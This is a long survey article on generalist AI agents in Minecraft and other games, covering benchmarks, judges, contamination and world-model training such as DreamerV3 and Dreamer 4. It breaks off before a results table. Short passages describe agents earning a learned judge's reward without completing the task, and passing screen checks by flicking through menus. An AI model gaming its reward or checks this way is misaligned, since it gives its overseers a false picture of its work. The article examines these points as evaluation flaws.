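# Generalist agents in Minecraft and other open-ended game worlds, and what they show about transfer

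## The game, the agents and four kinds of transfer

A generalist game agent is a computer program that pursues many different tasks in a game, whereas older game-playing programs learned to win one contest with fixed rules. Researchers call these agents embodied because each controls a body in a physical or simulated world and perceives the results of its own actions. Since about 2019, much of the research on them has taken place in Minecraft, a video game that researchers call an open-ended world because it has no fixed goal and no practical limit on the tasks a player can attempt. Most of that research is about transfer, which is whether skill or knowledge from one setting still works in a setting the agent has not met before.

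### How the game works

The Swedish company Mojang released Minecraft in 2011, and the game has since sold more than 425 million copies. The player sees through the eyes of a character in a landscape of metre-wide cubes of dirt, stone, wood, sand, water and ore. The player can break almost any block, carry it off and place it somewhere else. Software generates the landscape from a number called the seed, which is usually random, so a new game almost always has a new map. In Survival mode, the standard way to play, the character starts with nothing, gets hungry, and can drown, burn, fall or lose a fight with the monsters that appear in the dark. A player who dies returns to a starting point, but the items they were carrying stay where they died and vanish after five minutes.

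Most of the game's structure comes from crafting, or combining materials into items. Many items require other items first, and these dependencies form the technology tree. In *MineRL*, Guss, Houghton and colleagues (2019) counted 371 items in the tree and estimated that one player would need several hundred hours to cover them all.

The branch that researchers use most runs from wood to diamond. The player hits a tree to get logs, turns the logs into planks, and turns the planks into sticks and a crafting table, a block for making larger items, starting with a wooden pickaxe. The wooden pickaxe can mine stone, which is used to make a better pickaxe that can mine iron ore. A furnace smelts the ore into ingots for an iron pickaxe, which is needed to mine diamonds. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) reports that the median proficient human player had a crafting table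 after 50 seconds and stone tools after 2.3 minutes. A diamond pickaxe usually took more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 consecutive key and mouse actions.

After obtaining diamond, the player can go on to kill the Ender Dragon, which is the nearest thing the game has to an ending. The player first builds a portal to the Nether, an underworld full of lava, and kills creatures there for blaze powder. Mixing the powder with pearls from another creature makes Eyes of Ender. A thrown Eye flies towards a buried stronghold, where twelve Eyes open a second portal to the dragon and the ten crystals that keep healing it. The credits roll once the dragon is killed, but the player can go on playing afterwards. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) divides the route into thirteen dependent steps, which a team of four AI agents completed in a single run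 of 27 hours.

### Why researchers chose it

Most games come with a score, and a program that learns to raise it learns little beyond that game. *MINEDOJO* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses Minecraft because it has no specific reward to maximise and no storyline, so researchers can define as many tasks as they can think of. The game's technology tree also gives them a ready-made measure of how far an agent got. People have posted many Minecraft videos, guides and forum threads online, which serve as training material.

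That last advantage complicates the study of transfer, because a model trained on thousands of Minecraft guides is not a beginner when it starts to play. Faldor and colleagues say that their run cannot show whether the agents could play a game they had never seen.

The shared tools date from 2016. *The Malmo Platform for Artificial Intelligence Experimentation* (Johnson, Hofmann and colleagues, 2016) presented a layer of software on top of Minecraft through which a program could sense the world and act in it. Microsoft first announced the platform in March of that year as Project AIX and released it as open source in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft opens its Minecraft AI research tool to the public* (2016). Part of the appeal was that a shared platform would make results easier to compare. In Microsoft's *Project Malmo, which lets researchers use Minecraft for AI research*, José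 Hernández-Orallo, an early user, complained that researchers kept building private test systems, which made such comparisons hard.

Guss and colleagues found in 2019 that much of the early work with Malmo used toy tasks, with two-dimensional movement, discrete positions or small artificial maps. They attributed this to the difficulty of the full game and responded with MineRL, a dataset of more than 500 hours of human play from a public server. The dataset contains over 60 million pairs, each matching a moment of the game with the action the player took.

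The accompanying contest, described in *The MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (Guss, Codel and colleagues, 2019), had one main task, ObtainDiamond, in which an agent starts at a random place with nothing and must get a diamond within 15 minutes. Iron is about 20 times as common as diamond, and the organisers judged that an agent exploring at random had practically no chance. Unusually, contestants would submit a learning program instead of a finished agent, and the organisers would train it from scratch for four days on a version of the game with textures the contestants had not seen. This rule kept teams from winning through sheer computing power or code hand-written for one set of textures.

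By 2022 researchers had begun using material from the internet. Fan's group released thousands of tasks described in English, along with a library of videos and web pages, and Baker's group trained an agent on online video. Later work covered many games at once. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and names SIMA (2024), SIMA 2 and Game-TARS (both 2025) and NitroGen (2026), each of which uses one trained network across a varied collection of games. The SIMA agents follow instructions in ordinary language, while NitroGen receives no instructions and learns short sequences of seeing and acting.

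### What an agent observes and how it learns

The standard vocabulary for all these systems comes from the mathematics of decisions under incomplete information. The state is everything that is true of the game world at a given moment, down to the contents of every chest. The observation is the part of it that reaches the agent, for instance the picture on the screen. An action is one thing the agent does next, such as a key press, and the policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent has observed into its next action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the policy like this:

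$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, g), \qquad h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

At time *t*, the agent samples an action *a* from its policy π, given the task *g* and the history *h* of all observations *o* and actions so far. The policy uses this history rather than the full state because the game is partially observable, meaning that the agent never has access to the full state. Memory therefore matters, since the agent may need to remember a chest that is still in the world but no longer on the screen.

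Zhu also separates the task from the environment *e*, which determines how the world responds to actions and what the agent observes. In Minecraft, *e* covers the map and the rules. The agent isn't given *e*, so it has to infer what it needs from the history. This distinction is useful because a test can change either the task or the environment while keeping the other fixed.

Reinforcement learning is one of the two basic ways to train a policy. The designers write a numerical reward, and training adjusts the policy to increase its expected total reward as the agent acts. ObtainDiamond, for example, gave a large reward for the diamond and smaller ones for the items on the way. But an agent learns nothing from a reward it never reaches. Baker and colleagues point out that collecting a single log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, even when the agent already faces the tree. A policy that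 attacks at random half the time has a (1/2)^60 chance of making 60 attacks in a row on a given try, or about one in a billion billion.

Behaviour cloning trains an agent to copy recordings of people playing, so it does not depend on luck. Training makes the players' actions more probable under the policy by minimising the sum of −log π(*a*|*h*) over all the recorded moments. The recordings must include those actions, which ordinary video does not. Luo and colleagues note that the agent also learns the players' uneven skill. They describe reinforcement learning as having the opposite fault, since it can fit behaviour too closely to the reward and the world used in training.

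Current systems are mostly trained in stages. Pretraining is a long first round of training on large and varied data, such as internet text or many hours of video, and is not aimed at any single task. Fine-tuning trains the resulting model further on a smaller, more specific dataset or task, by behaviour cloning or reinforcement learning. Training changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

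### Two ways to mine three iron ore

The difficulty of a Minecraft task depends heavily on how the agent connects to the game. With a screen-and-keyboard interface, the agent sees only the pixels a player sees and acts through keys, mouse or gamepad. With a code interface, it reads the game's state as text and acts by running programs, often through Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library for Minecraft bots.

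| | Screen and keyboard | Code |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | The picture on the screen, up to 20 times a second | Text giving its position, health, inventory and the blocks around it, including ore behind solid rock |
| What it must work out | Which pixels are ore and how far off; where to dig if no ore is in view; whether the pickaxe in hand is good enough | Whether the inventory holds a good enough pickaxe; which functions to call; what an error message means |
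| What it must execute | Turn, walk, aim, hold the attack button until the block breaks, pick up what drops; repeat twice | One short program |

The gap in the bottom row is large. In the run that Faldor and colleagues describe, the median program ran for 33.5 seconds, with a plugin planning the walking routes. An agent at the keyboard, choosing 20 actions a second, would make 670 choices in that time. *HISTEVE 1.0* (Tang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) explains that menus add a further difficulty. The same mouse movement turns the camera while the player is walking and moves a cursor once a crafting menu is open, and a network that learns both together can get worse at each. Their agent mixes the approaches, with a planner that picks the next small task in words and a single network that carries it out by keyboard and mouse.

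An agent using the code interface still has to know that iron needs a stone pickaxe, and 22% of the programs in the 27-hour run ended in an error. But the library handles much of what takes up a human player's time, above all finding things. Faldor and colleagues list this first among the limits of their result and say that playing from pixels remains much harder. Success through code is therefore evidence about planning and programming, but it provides very little evidence about perception or motor control.

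The choice also affects which other games an agent can play. Any computer game that a person can play has a screen and controls, but many have no equivalent of Mineflayer. Tang and colleagues raise this practical objection to agents that depend on such libraries.

### Four kinds of transfer

In this literature, "it generalises" can mean several things, some much more demanding than others. The tests fall into four kinds, depending on what is new to the agent: the map, the task, the game, or a move between games and other settings.

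A new map changes the layout but keeps the controls, recipes and physics. Each new Minecraft world is randomly generated, so this test is almost automatic. It is the mildest of the four kinds of transfer, but an agent can still fail it. In 2020, Cobbe and colleagues showed that agents could memorise their training levels and do worse on held-out levels in Procgen, a set of 16 simple game-like environments with generated levels.

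A new task in the same game keeps the world and changes the goal. Such tasks vary in how new they are. In the MineRL recordings, Guss and colleagues found that players on the way to a diamond collect wood, torches and iron ore, all of which the iron pickaxe also requires, while cooking meat shares only some of those steps. An agent that can make the pickaxe can therefore already do most of the diamond task. Luo and colleagues give a cleaner example with Gamer, an agent trained on the role-playing game Honkai: Star Rail. On two side quests that its developers kept out of training, its success rates rose from 34.4% and 47.9% after pretraining to 80.0% and 83.6% after reinforcement learning. The game itself was familiar, but practice elsewhere in it evidently helped with quests the agent had not practised.

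Within a single game, a change of rules can be harder for an agent to handle than a change of goal. Farebrother and colleagues found in 2018 that policies for Atari games could fail when the experimenters switched the game to another of its built-in modes.

In a new game, the appearance, rules, goals and controls may all change at once. The usual test uses a held-out game, which the developers excluded from the agent's action training. The pretraining data may still have included text or video about that game. Luo and colleagues also warn that an agent may succeed by using skills that many games share, such as walking around and using objects, so its success does not necessarily show that it worked out unfamiliar rules.

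Transfer outside games means transfer to robots, realistic simulations of buildings, or ordinary computer work. Researchers have hoped for this since the platforms first appeared. When Microsoft released Malmo, it spoke of cooking, laundry and driving. Baker and colleagues later proposed that their method would suit general computer use, though they had tested it only in Minecraft. Faldor and colleagues argue that complex software engineering requires the same long-horizon coding and coordination as killing the dragon. That may well be right, but a run inside Minecraft does not test it.

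Each kind of transfer can be strong or weak. In the strong form, the agent succeeds at something new zero-shot, with no further training on it. In the weak form, it learns the new thing faster, or gets further, after fine-tuning. The model of Baker and colleagues got no further than a crafting table zero-shot, but it made stone tools after fine-tuning on recordings of people building houses. Crediting such a gain to pretraining requires a comparison with a network trained from scratch on the same recordings. Baker and colleagues ran that comparison, and the network trained from scratch did much worse. Some language-model agents fall between the two forms because they keep notes as they play, so a late attempt draws on every earlier one even though the weights never change.

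Finally, it matters what the developers carried over. They can reuse only a learning algorithm. DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system, used one set of training settings on more than 150 tasks, but it learned a separate policy for each, so nothing it learned in one task helped with another. The MineRL contest also tested algorithms, because it required retraining from scratch. Developers can also reuse an interface. Cradle, an agent from 2025, takes screenshots as input and controls the keyboard and mouse, both in games and in other applications. This makes it easy to connect to a new program, but it may not do anything useful there.

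Only the reuse of trained weights can carry learned skill from one game to another, and even then the skill may be narrow. In 2026 experiments summarised by Luo and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of data, the diversity of game worlds and the size of the model across 120 configurations. Early in training, the agents improved both in the worlds they had trained on and in others, apparently because they were learning to handle the interface. Later gains were limited to the training worlds and related ones.

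## How success and generalisation are measured

To turn a task such as "mine three iron ore" into a test, researchers must decide where the agent starts, what instruction it receives, how long it has, and who or what judges the result. An agent that starts beside exposed ore with a stone pickaxe has a far easier job than one that starts on the surface with nothing, even though both receive the same instruction. These choices largely determine whether a high score is evidence of transfer.

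### MineDojo's task suite

Fan and colleagues write each automatically checkable task in their MineDojo suite as a list of five parts:

$$T = (G, \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{I}, f_S, f_R)$$

MineDojo defines each of its programmatic tasks with a goal in plain English, such as crafting a gold pickaxe, written advice on how to reach it, and a start state that covers the agent's inventory, the terrain and the weather. A success test takes the current state of the game and returns 1 if the agent has reached the goal and 0 if it hasn't. A few tasks also have a reward for partial progress, but most don't because such rewards take a lot of work to write by hand.

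The suite has 1,581 of these "programmatic" tasks in four categories: surviving for a set number of days, harvesting materials, climbing the technology tree, and combat. They come from templates that vary the terrain, the quantity or the starting inventory, so the agent needs far fewer than 1,581 skills. Another 1,560 tasks are "creative", such as building a haunted house with a zombie inside. These have no *f*<sub>S</sub>, because nobody knows how to write a function that recognises when such a task has been completed. Fan's group wrote 216 of the creative tasks, took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials and got 302 from the language model GPT-3.

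Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *MCU*, criticise MineDojo's list of creative tasks for including duplicates, such as two entries for a Nether portal, and tasks they considered too hard even for people, such as designing and building a transport system for a city. In practice, researchers test on a small selection of MineDojo's tasks. Fan's group suggests 64 starter tasks and used 12 in its own experiments, so two papers reporting MineDojo results may be based on quite different tasks.

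### Three kinds of judge

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a test suite for an agent that plays many 3D games through the screen, keyboard and mouse. The suite uses three methods to judge success, mainly because games differ in how much information they share with other software.

In research environments, and in MineDojo, a program reads the game's state and checks, for example, whether the agent has gathered wood. Commercial games rarely allow this, so for those the team writes programs that recognise text on the screen, such as a pop-up or a menu title, and sometimes check pixel colours or the agent's key presses. Someone has to write each check by hand, but it can then score any number of attempts. The checks for commercial games work only for outcomes that a program can recognise from the screen or the agent's actions.

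For the remaining tasks, people watch a video of the attempt and decide whether the agent succeeded. Each video gets five independent ratings because raters do not always agree. Human rating costs more than the automatic checks but covers a wider range of tasks.

The SIMA Team also tightened the automatic checks it had used for its first agent. Suppose an agent told to open the map flicks through every menu until the map appears for an instant. A check that looks only for the first matching word would count this as a success. Where it makes sense, the matching text must now stay on the screen for several seconds, which favours an agent that stops once it has finished. Some tasks also limit how many actions the agent may take after completion. An agent that keeps pressing keys may not have recognised that it was done, and could undo its work or spoil the start of the next task.

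The team also added many more chained tasks, in which the agent gets each new instruction after completing the previous one and succeeds only if it completes the whole chain. These tasks are closer to how a person would use the agent, and they are much harder. An agent that completes each step 80% of the time, independently of the others, completes a chain of three only 51% of the time.

Because of these changes, the older SIMA agent scores lower on the new suite than on the original, even though the agent itself has not become worse. Its published 2024 scores are therefore not a valid baseline for its successor.

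### Models as judges

BASALT, a Minecraft contest judged by people, had only four tasks. Human rating becomes expensive when there are thousands, so researchers have tried using vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, to score recordings of agents.

Fan's group trained an early judge of this kind, MineCLIP, on YouTube clips and their transcripts. It measures how well 16 frames of video match a written goal. On four creative tasks, including digging a hole and finding an ocean, its labels matched people's almost perfectly, with F1 scores between 97 and 100. F1 combines the share of the judge's "success" labels that were right with the share of real successes it detected, and the maximum score is 100.

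The group also used MineCLIP as the only reward when training agents on those four tasks, and then to score the trained agents. This is a problem because training can produce behaviour that earns a high MineCLIP score without completing the task. The agreement figures come from 200 recordings per task that people had selected, so they give limited assurance that MineCLIP's scores are reliable for agents trained on them. The same concern applies when agents practise on tasks that a model scores.

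MCU, a framework by Zheng and colleagues, uses the language model GPT-4o to grade agents in Minecraft. It contains 3,452 "atomic" tasks, each with a single goal such as mining stone, which researchers can combine into longer ones. GPT-4o generates a start state for each task, and the simulator checks that it runs. GPT-4o then writes scoring criteria under six headings, including task progress, efficiency and creativity. It examines one frame in every 30 from a recording of the agent's attempt and gives a grade between 0 and 1 under each heading.

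To check this judge, Zheng's group asked 20 expert players which recording in each pair was better. The reported 91.5% agreement with people is an average F1 score over the six headings. The score for task progress, the heading closest to ordinary success, was 84.0 overall and 62.0 on crafting tasks. MineCLIP averaged 34.6 on the same test, so its near-perfect agreement on four simple tasks did not carry over to a wider set. The comparison used only the 236 pairs in which a player had picked a winner, leaving out ties and pairs in which both attempts were bad. The excluded pairs are often the hardest to judge.

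In a second, more informative check, people graded recordings individually. GPT-4o's grades were only slightly less consistent with people's than people's were with each other. The correlation between GPT-4o and people was 0.78 for task progress and 0.63 for creativity, compared with 0.83 and 0.69 between one person and another. However, average progress doesn't show how often an agent succeeds, because a score of 0.5 could come from an agent that always gets halfway or from one that finishes half the time.

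### Finding what is out of sight

Even with an accurate judge, a score can mislead if the agent's tools did the work that the test was supposed to measure. In *EviCraft*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examine a common case, in which an agent with a code interface can call a function that mines a named type of block. The function's handwritten code searches the loaded part of the map, including buried ore, picks a matching block and walks the character to it. An unfamiliar map is then much less of a test, because the tool already has access to it.

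EviCraft is a modified Minecraft server that controls what information the agent and its tools can access. Under the line-of-sight rule, a block enters the agent's records only if a straight line from the character's eyes reaches it or the character touches it. Under the loaded-map rule, which copies the access Mineflayer gives, the records contain every block and creature within roughly 64 blocks horizontally, at any depth. The models, prompts, tools and worlds are the same under both rules.

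The line-of-sight rule still gives the agent a lot of information. The agent can see in all directions at once, even in the dark, and the server correctly identifies every visible block. The test therefore measures whether an agent knows where to look and hardly tests visual recognition.

Six language models played in ten worlds, five times in each world under each rule. In the Survival task they had one hour of game time to get as far as possible towards activating the portal to the dragon, with 22 milestones worth between 10 and 300 points. In Discovery they had two hours to collect as many different types of item as they could. Yi and colleagues report these average final scores:

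| Model | Survival points: line of sight | Survival points: loaded map | Item types: line of sight | Item types: loaded map |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 154.4 | 198.0 | 136.8 | 171.9 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 139.6 | 176.8 | 118.7 | 132.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 137.8 | 177.8 | 93.8 | 113.6 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 136.4 | 168.6 | 69.0 | 83.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 122.0 | 157.8 | 54.5 | 74.5 |
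| Qwen 3.5 9B | 46.2 | 56.2 | 19.4 | 18.8 |

In Survival, scores depended more on the rule than on which of the stronger models was used. Kimi, the best of the six, scored lower under the line-of-sight rule than any of the three Flash models did with the loaded map. Diamonds were the main obstacle. The Flash models reached a diamond in 32% to 40% of runs when they had to find it themselves, and in 76% to 94% when their tools could detect it through rock. Doubling the time raised DeepSeek's rate only from 32% to 46%. The smallest model gained little from the loaded map, apparently because it often could not carry out the steps needed even when given the ore's location.

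Further experiments support the explanation that hidden targets cause the gap. When Yi's group removed only the line-of-sight requirement, 93% of the Survival gap closed for DeepSeek and 96% for GLM. They also split the Survival route into eleven stages and ran DeepSeek on each separately. In the five stages with nothing hidden, it succeeded 148 times out of 150 under the line-of-sight rule and 149 times with the loaded map. In the five that required a search, it succeeded 41 times under the line-of-sight rule and 125 times with the loaded map.

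Some earlier agents limit what the language model sees but leave its tools unrestricted. When Yi's group tested this setup, it closed 70% of the gap for DeepSeek and 98% for GLM, so restricting the model's own observations is clearly not enough.

The search was difficult but possible. Human operators with the same functions and line-of-sight information found a diamond in 22 of 30 attempts at that stage, compared with 11 for DeepSeek. The main results come from one agent program, and a different design might search better. Existing Mineflayer agents cannot run on EviCraft unchanged, so the experiments reproduce those agents' access to the map but do not test the agents themselves.

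### What the agent has met before

Contamination means test material, or something close to it, was in the agent's training data. If the agent then succeeds from memory, its score will overstate how well it handles new situations.

Most directly, an agent could memorise the map, since the same seed always gives the same landscape. EviCraft's ten worlds use seeds 100 to 109 with fixed starting points, and the benchmark is public, so a future agent trained on those worlds could learn where the diamonds are. Testing on fresh seeds would prevent this.

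Most commercial games have a fixed map, which makes it harder to test an agent in places it hasn't seen in training. The SIMA Team starts its tests from saved game states that are absent from the training data, but acknowledges that the maps, menus and items are often the same. An agent that succeeds from a new starting point may therefore still be relying on its knowledge of the map.

Start states can also inflate the score of an agent that has memorised nothing. Zheng's group tested GROOT, an agent that takes a demonstration video as its instruction, on easy and hard versions of six tasks. In the easy version of "sleep in bed", the bed stood in front of the agent on an empty plain. In the hard version, both were inside a house, and the agent sometimes opened a chest or walked out of the door. Its average progress on this task fell from 0.85 to 0.50. Across the six tasks, the average fell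 from 0.50 to 0.36, although it rose slightly for mining iron ore. Each version had only ten attempts, so the differences on individual tasks are rough, but the bed example shows how testing from a narrow set of start states can hide how fragile a skill is.

Text and video about the game are a broader source of contamination. The SIMA Team kept Minecraft out of its agent's gameplay training, but the agent is built on Gemini, a general model with considerable prior knowledge of Minecraft. The team included MineDojo partly to find out how far that knowledge would help. This is a reasonable test, but success means the agent can connect what it has read or watched to actions in a game it has not practised, which is different from working out unfamiliar rules.

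Newer games reduce this problem. The team also tested its agent in ASKA, a Viking survival game available since June 2024. Much less material exists about ASKA, though some could still have been in the pretraining data. A version of Minecraft with altered recipes would be a stricter test, because remembered recipes would then be wrong.

Developers can also supply the knowledge themselves. EviCraft's agent program includes handwritten guides that list the depths where ores occur and recommend a mining pattern for diamonds. The models that found diamonds under the line-of-sight rule therefore did not have to discover where diamonds tend to be.

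### Clocks and human players

Time limits differ between tests because some pause the game while the agent thinks. In EviCraft, the world moves only while a tool is running or the character is dead, so a model can plan for five minutes while a monster stands still in front of it, without using any of its hour. Agents that play through the screen usually get no such pause. The SIMA Team built its agent on a small, fast version of Gemini because a more capable one would respond too slowly. Doing well in a game that pauses is evidence of planning ability, but the same agent might do badly in a game that keeps running.

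Time limits affect human baselines too. Some SIMA tasks allowed only three seconds, and experienced players often ran out of time because they weren't paying attention at the start, the network lagged or the controls were fiddly. The team therefore reports human scores both with and without the limit. If an agent matches people only under the limit, part of the reason may be that it enters commands faster.

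For games that the agent had not trained on, the team recruited people who had not played them either. After two or three tasks these people no longer counted as beginners, so the team used only their first attempts. An agent that matches this baseline performs as well as a person in their first few minutes with the game. Because people keep improving while the agent's weights stay fixed during the test, a comparison half an hour later could look very different.

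### Eight successes in fifteen attempts

The SIMA Team ran each of its 50 MineDojo tasks from 15 random configurations. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of the 15 attempts at one task, or 53%. Its true success rate, meaning the rate it would reach over a very large number of attempts, could be quite different. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

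Here *p̂* is the observed success rate, 8/15, *n* is the number of attempts, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.527 ± 0.225, so the agent's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 75%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in roughly 95% of cases.

Now suppose a second agent succeeds 11 times out of 15, or 73%, with an interval from 48% to 89%. Combining the two agents' intervals by a standard method gives a difference of anywhere from 13 points in favour of the first to 48 points in favour of the second, so these results don't establish which agent is better. The second agent would need 13 successes for the range to exclude zero, and then only barely. With 100 attempts each, the number Fan's group recommends, rates of 53% and 73% would put the second agent between 7 and 32 points ahead.

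Averaging over 50 tasks gives 750 attempts and a much more precise figure for those tasks. But a claim about Minecraft tasks in general also depends on how varied and representative the 50 are, and running each one more often does not change that.

Researchers can compare two conditions more precisely with the same number of runs by testing both in the same worlds, so that an easy map helps both equally. Yi's group did this and calculated its uncertainty from the difference between the two conditions in each of the ten worlds. For Kimi, the loaded map added 43.6 Survival points, with a 95% interval of 36.4 to 50.8.

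An agent's success rate also depends on randomness in training, which can't be measured by testing one trained agent repeatedly. Fan and colleagues trained a cow-milking agent three times, from different random starting points, and tested each version in 200 attempts. The average success rate was 64.5%, with a spread of 37.1 points between training runs. Two hundred attempts are enough to estimate one version's success rate to within about seven points, so most of that spread came from differences in training. Researchers who train each agent only once could easily mistake such a difference for an advantage of their method.

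## Reinforcement learning in worlds the experimenters control

Researchers who run their own copies of a game can decide what earns a reward, what data the agent learns from and which rules apply. Changing one of these while keeping the rest fixed makes it easier to tell where a skill came from and whether it still works after a change. In Minecraft, much of this work has focused on getting a diamond.

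### Why trial and error rarely reaches a diamond

Researchers divide the route to a diamond into 12 items, starting with a log and ending with the diamond. An agent with a 75% chance of getting each item once it has the earlier ones would get the diamond in about 3% of games. An agent that is still learning does far worse, and it gets the least practice at the late steps because it seldom reaches them.

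Delay makes this harder. Reinforcement learning usually gives less weight to a reward the further away it is, using a discount factor γ slightly below 1. The quantity that the agent learns to increase is the return:

$$R_t = \sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{\tau} r_{t+\tau}$$

With γ = 0.997, the value used in the experiments below, a reward 1,000 actions (50 seconds of play) ahead counts for 5% of its full value. A diamond 24,000 actions (20 minutes) ahead counts for less than one part in 10^31. A reward for the diamond alone would therefore give an untrained agent practically no information about whether to hit the nearest tree, so researchers also reward the items collected along the way, as the MineRL contest did.

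### DreamerV3: practice inside a learned model

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) describe DreamerV3 in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. To their knowledge, it is the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human recordings or a planned sequence of easier tasks. It trains three neural networks together. The world model predicts what the agent will observe next, given its actions. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a situation, and the actor, or policy, chooses actions.

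The agent plays the game and stores what happens, and the stored play trains the world model. At each moment *t*, the model works with a compressed code *z* for the current observation *o*, and a running summary *h* of everything before it:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$$

The first formula updates the summary using the previous code and action. The second computes the current code from the real observation, while the third predicts it from the summary alone. Training brings these two codes closer together, and also trains the model to reconstruct the observation and to predict the reward and whether the game continues.

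The model can then run without the game. Starting from a moment of stored play, the actor picks an action and the model predicts the next code and reward, and this repeats for 16 steps. The actor and critic learn their behaviour from these sequences, called imagined rollouts, which need less computation than playing the same steps in Minecraft.

Sixteen steps are only 0.8 seconds of Minecraft, so almost no rollout contains a diamond. The critic's estimates *v* fill the gap. Working backwards from the end of the rollout, the algorithm computes

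$$R^{\lambda}_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\left((1-\lambda)v_t + \lambda R^{\lambda}_{t+1}\right), \qquad R^{\lambda}_T = v_T$$

where *c* is 0 if the game has ended and 1 otherwise, and λ, set to 0.95, determines how far the calculation relies on the rest of the rollout rather than on the critic's estimate at that step. At the last step, the critic's estimate stands in for the whole future. Suppose the critic has learned that reward often follows when the agent is deep underground with an iron pickaxe. Actions that lead there then get credit even though the rollout stops long before any diamond. Training makes an action more likely when the return exceeds the critic's estimate, and a small bonus for randomness keeps the actor exploring. When the agent actually plays, it takes the actor's choice without imagining ahead.

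Much of the paper is about making one set of training settings work on very different tasks. Rewards are a particular problem because their size varies so much. In Atari, for example, a score of 20 is nearly perfect in Pong, while DreamerV3 scored over 1.5 million in Atlantis. For several of its predictions the algorithm compresses numbers with a function called symlog:

$$\mathrm{symlog}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1)$$

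This would turn those two scores into about 3 and 14, which one network can learn to predict with the same settings. The researchers could then run the algorithm on Minecraft, where a single training run takes days, without tuning it first.

### What DreamerV3 achieved in Minecraft

The preprint of the same work, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, gives the details of the Minecraft experiment. In each game, the agent received +1 the first time it obtained each of the 12 items. It also lost 0.01 for each heart of health lost and gained 0.01 for each heart restored. The rewards did not cover everything the agent had to learn; for example, an iron pickaxe takes three ingots, but only the first ingot earned a reward.

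The agent played an easier version of the game than people do. It saw an image of only 64 × 64 pixels, but it also received its exact health, hunger and breath levels and a count of every item it held. It crafted items with single actions instead of moving a cursor through menus. The researchers used a modified block-breaking setting from earlier work because a policy that samples its actions at random has trouble holding a key down for long. They kept the jump key pressed for 200 milliseconds for a similar reason. They also fixed a bug in the MineRL environment that ended the game when the agent broke diamond ore, often before it had picked up the diamond. After the fix, each game lasted until the character died or 30 minutes had passed.

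Training took 8.9 days on one graphics processor, with 64 copies of the game running at once. Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft* (2025) describes this as nine days of continuous play, but the agent got much more practice than that. Its 100 million steps, at 20 per second, amount to about 1,400 hours, or 58 days. (The preprint's figure of about 100 days does not fit its own step count.)

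All ten DreamerV3 training runs found at least one diamond in 58 days of play. None of the runs with three older algorithms, PPO, IMPALA and Rainbow, found any, although some got as far as an iron pickaxe. Even at the end of training, however, DreamerV3 got a diamond in only 0.4% of games. Its average total reward was 9.1, compared with 7.1 for IMPALA, the best of the others. A full set of items would earn about 12.

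The result is therefore strong evidence that the algorithm can discover the whole chain, but much weaker evidence that the agent can complete it reliably. Each game took place on a newly generated map, so the agent did carry what it had learned to new maps, but it never had to pursue a different goal or play under different rules.

Hafner and colleagues also compared versions on 14 tasks in which either the rewards or the reconstruction of observations no longer shaped the world model's internal codes. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction. This matters for transfer because learning to predict observations does not require a reward, so a model could in principle learn from recordings made for another purpose.

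### Dreamer 4: learning from recordings alone

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, an agent trained without interacting with Minecraft. It learned only from 2,541 hours of recorded play, including every key press and mouse movement, that OpenAI had paid people to produce for its Video PreTraining project. The researchers chose this approach with robots in mind, because a half-trained robot can do damage while it experiments. Dreamer 4 also has a harder interface than DreamerV3, since it sees only the screen and has to craft through the game's menus with a mouse.

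The world model first learns to predict video from past frames and actions. It generates each new frame by starting from random noise and removing the noise in stages. With 64 stages per frame, a basic version produced 0.8 frames per second. The researchers trained the model to remove more noise in each stage, so four stages were enough, and changed the network to run faster. The finished model produces 21 frames per second on a single processor, slightly faster than the game.

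Next, the researchers add a policy and a reward model, which here predicts whether the current task has been completed. Both learn from clips in which a player achieved one of 20 tasks, such as mining a log or placing a furnace. The world model keeps training on ordinary clips, because training only on successes would make its predictions too optimistic. The design also prevents the world model from using the task as an input, so its predictions can depend on the agent's actions but not directly on its goal.

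Finally, the policy practises in imagined rollouts, with this quantity to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1-\alpha}{|D^-|}\sum_{i\in D^-}\ln\pi_\theta(a_i|s_i)-\frac{\alpha}{|D^+|}\sum_{i\in D^+}\ln\pi_\theta(a_i|s_i)+\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(\cdot|s_i)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{prior}}(\cdot|s_i)\right]$$

*D*⁺ contains the imagined moments at which the return at least matched the critic's estimate, and *D*⁻ those at which it fell short. The first two terms make the actions in *D*⁻ less likely and those in *D*⁺ more likely. The last term penalises the policy for moving away from the one that copied people. This is sensible because the world model has learned only from human play, so a policy that moved far from human play could learn tricks that work in the model's mistaken predictions but fail in the game.

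The researchers then tested each agent in 1,000 real games of 60 minutes. The table gives the percentage of games in which it obtained each item:

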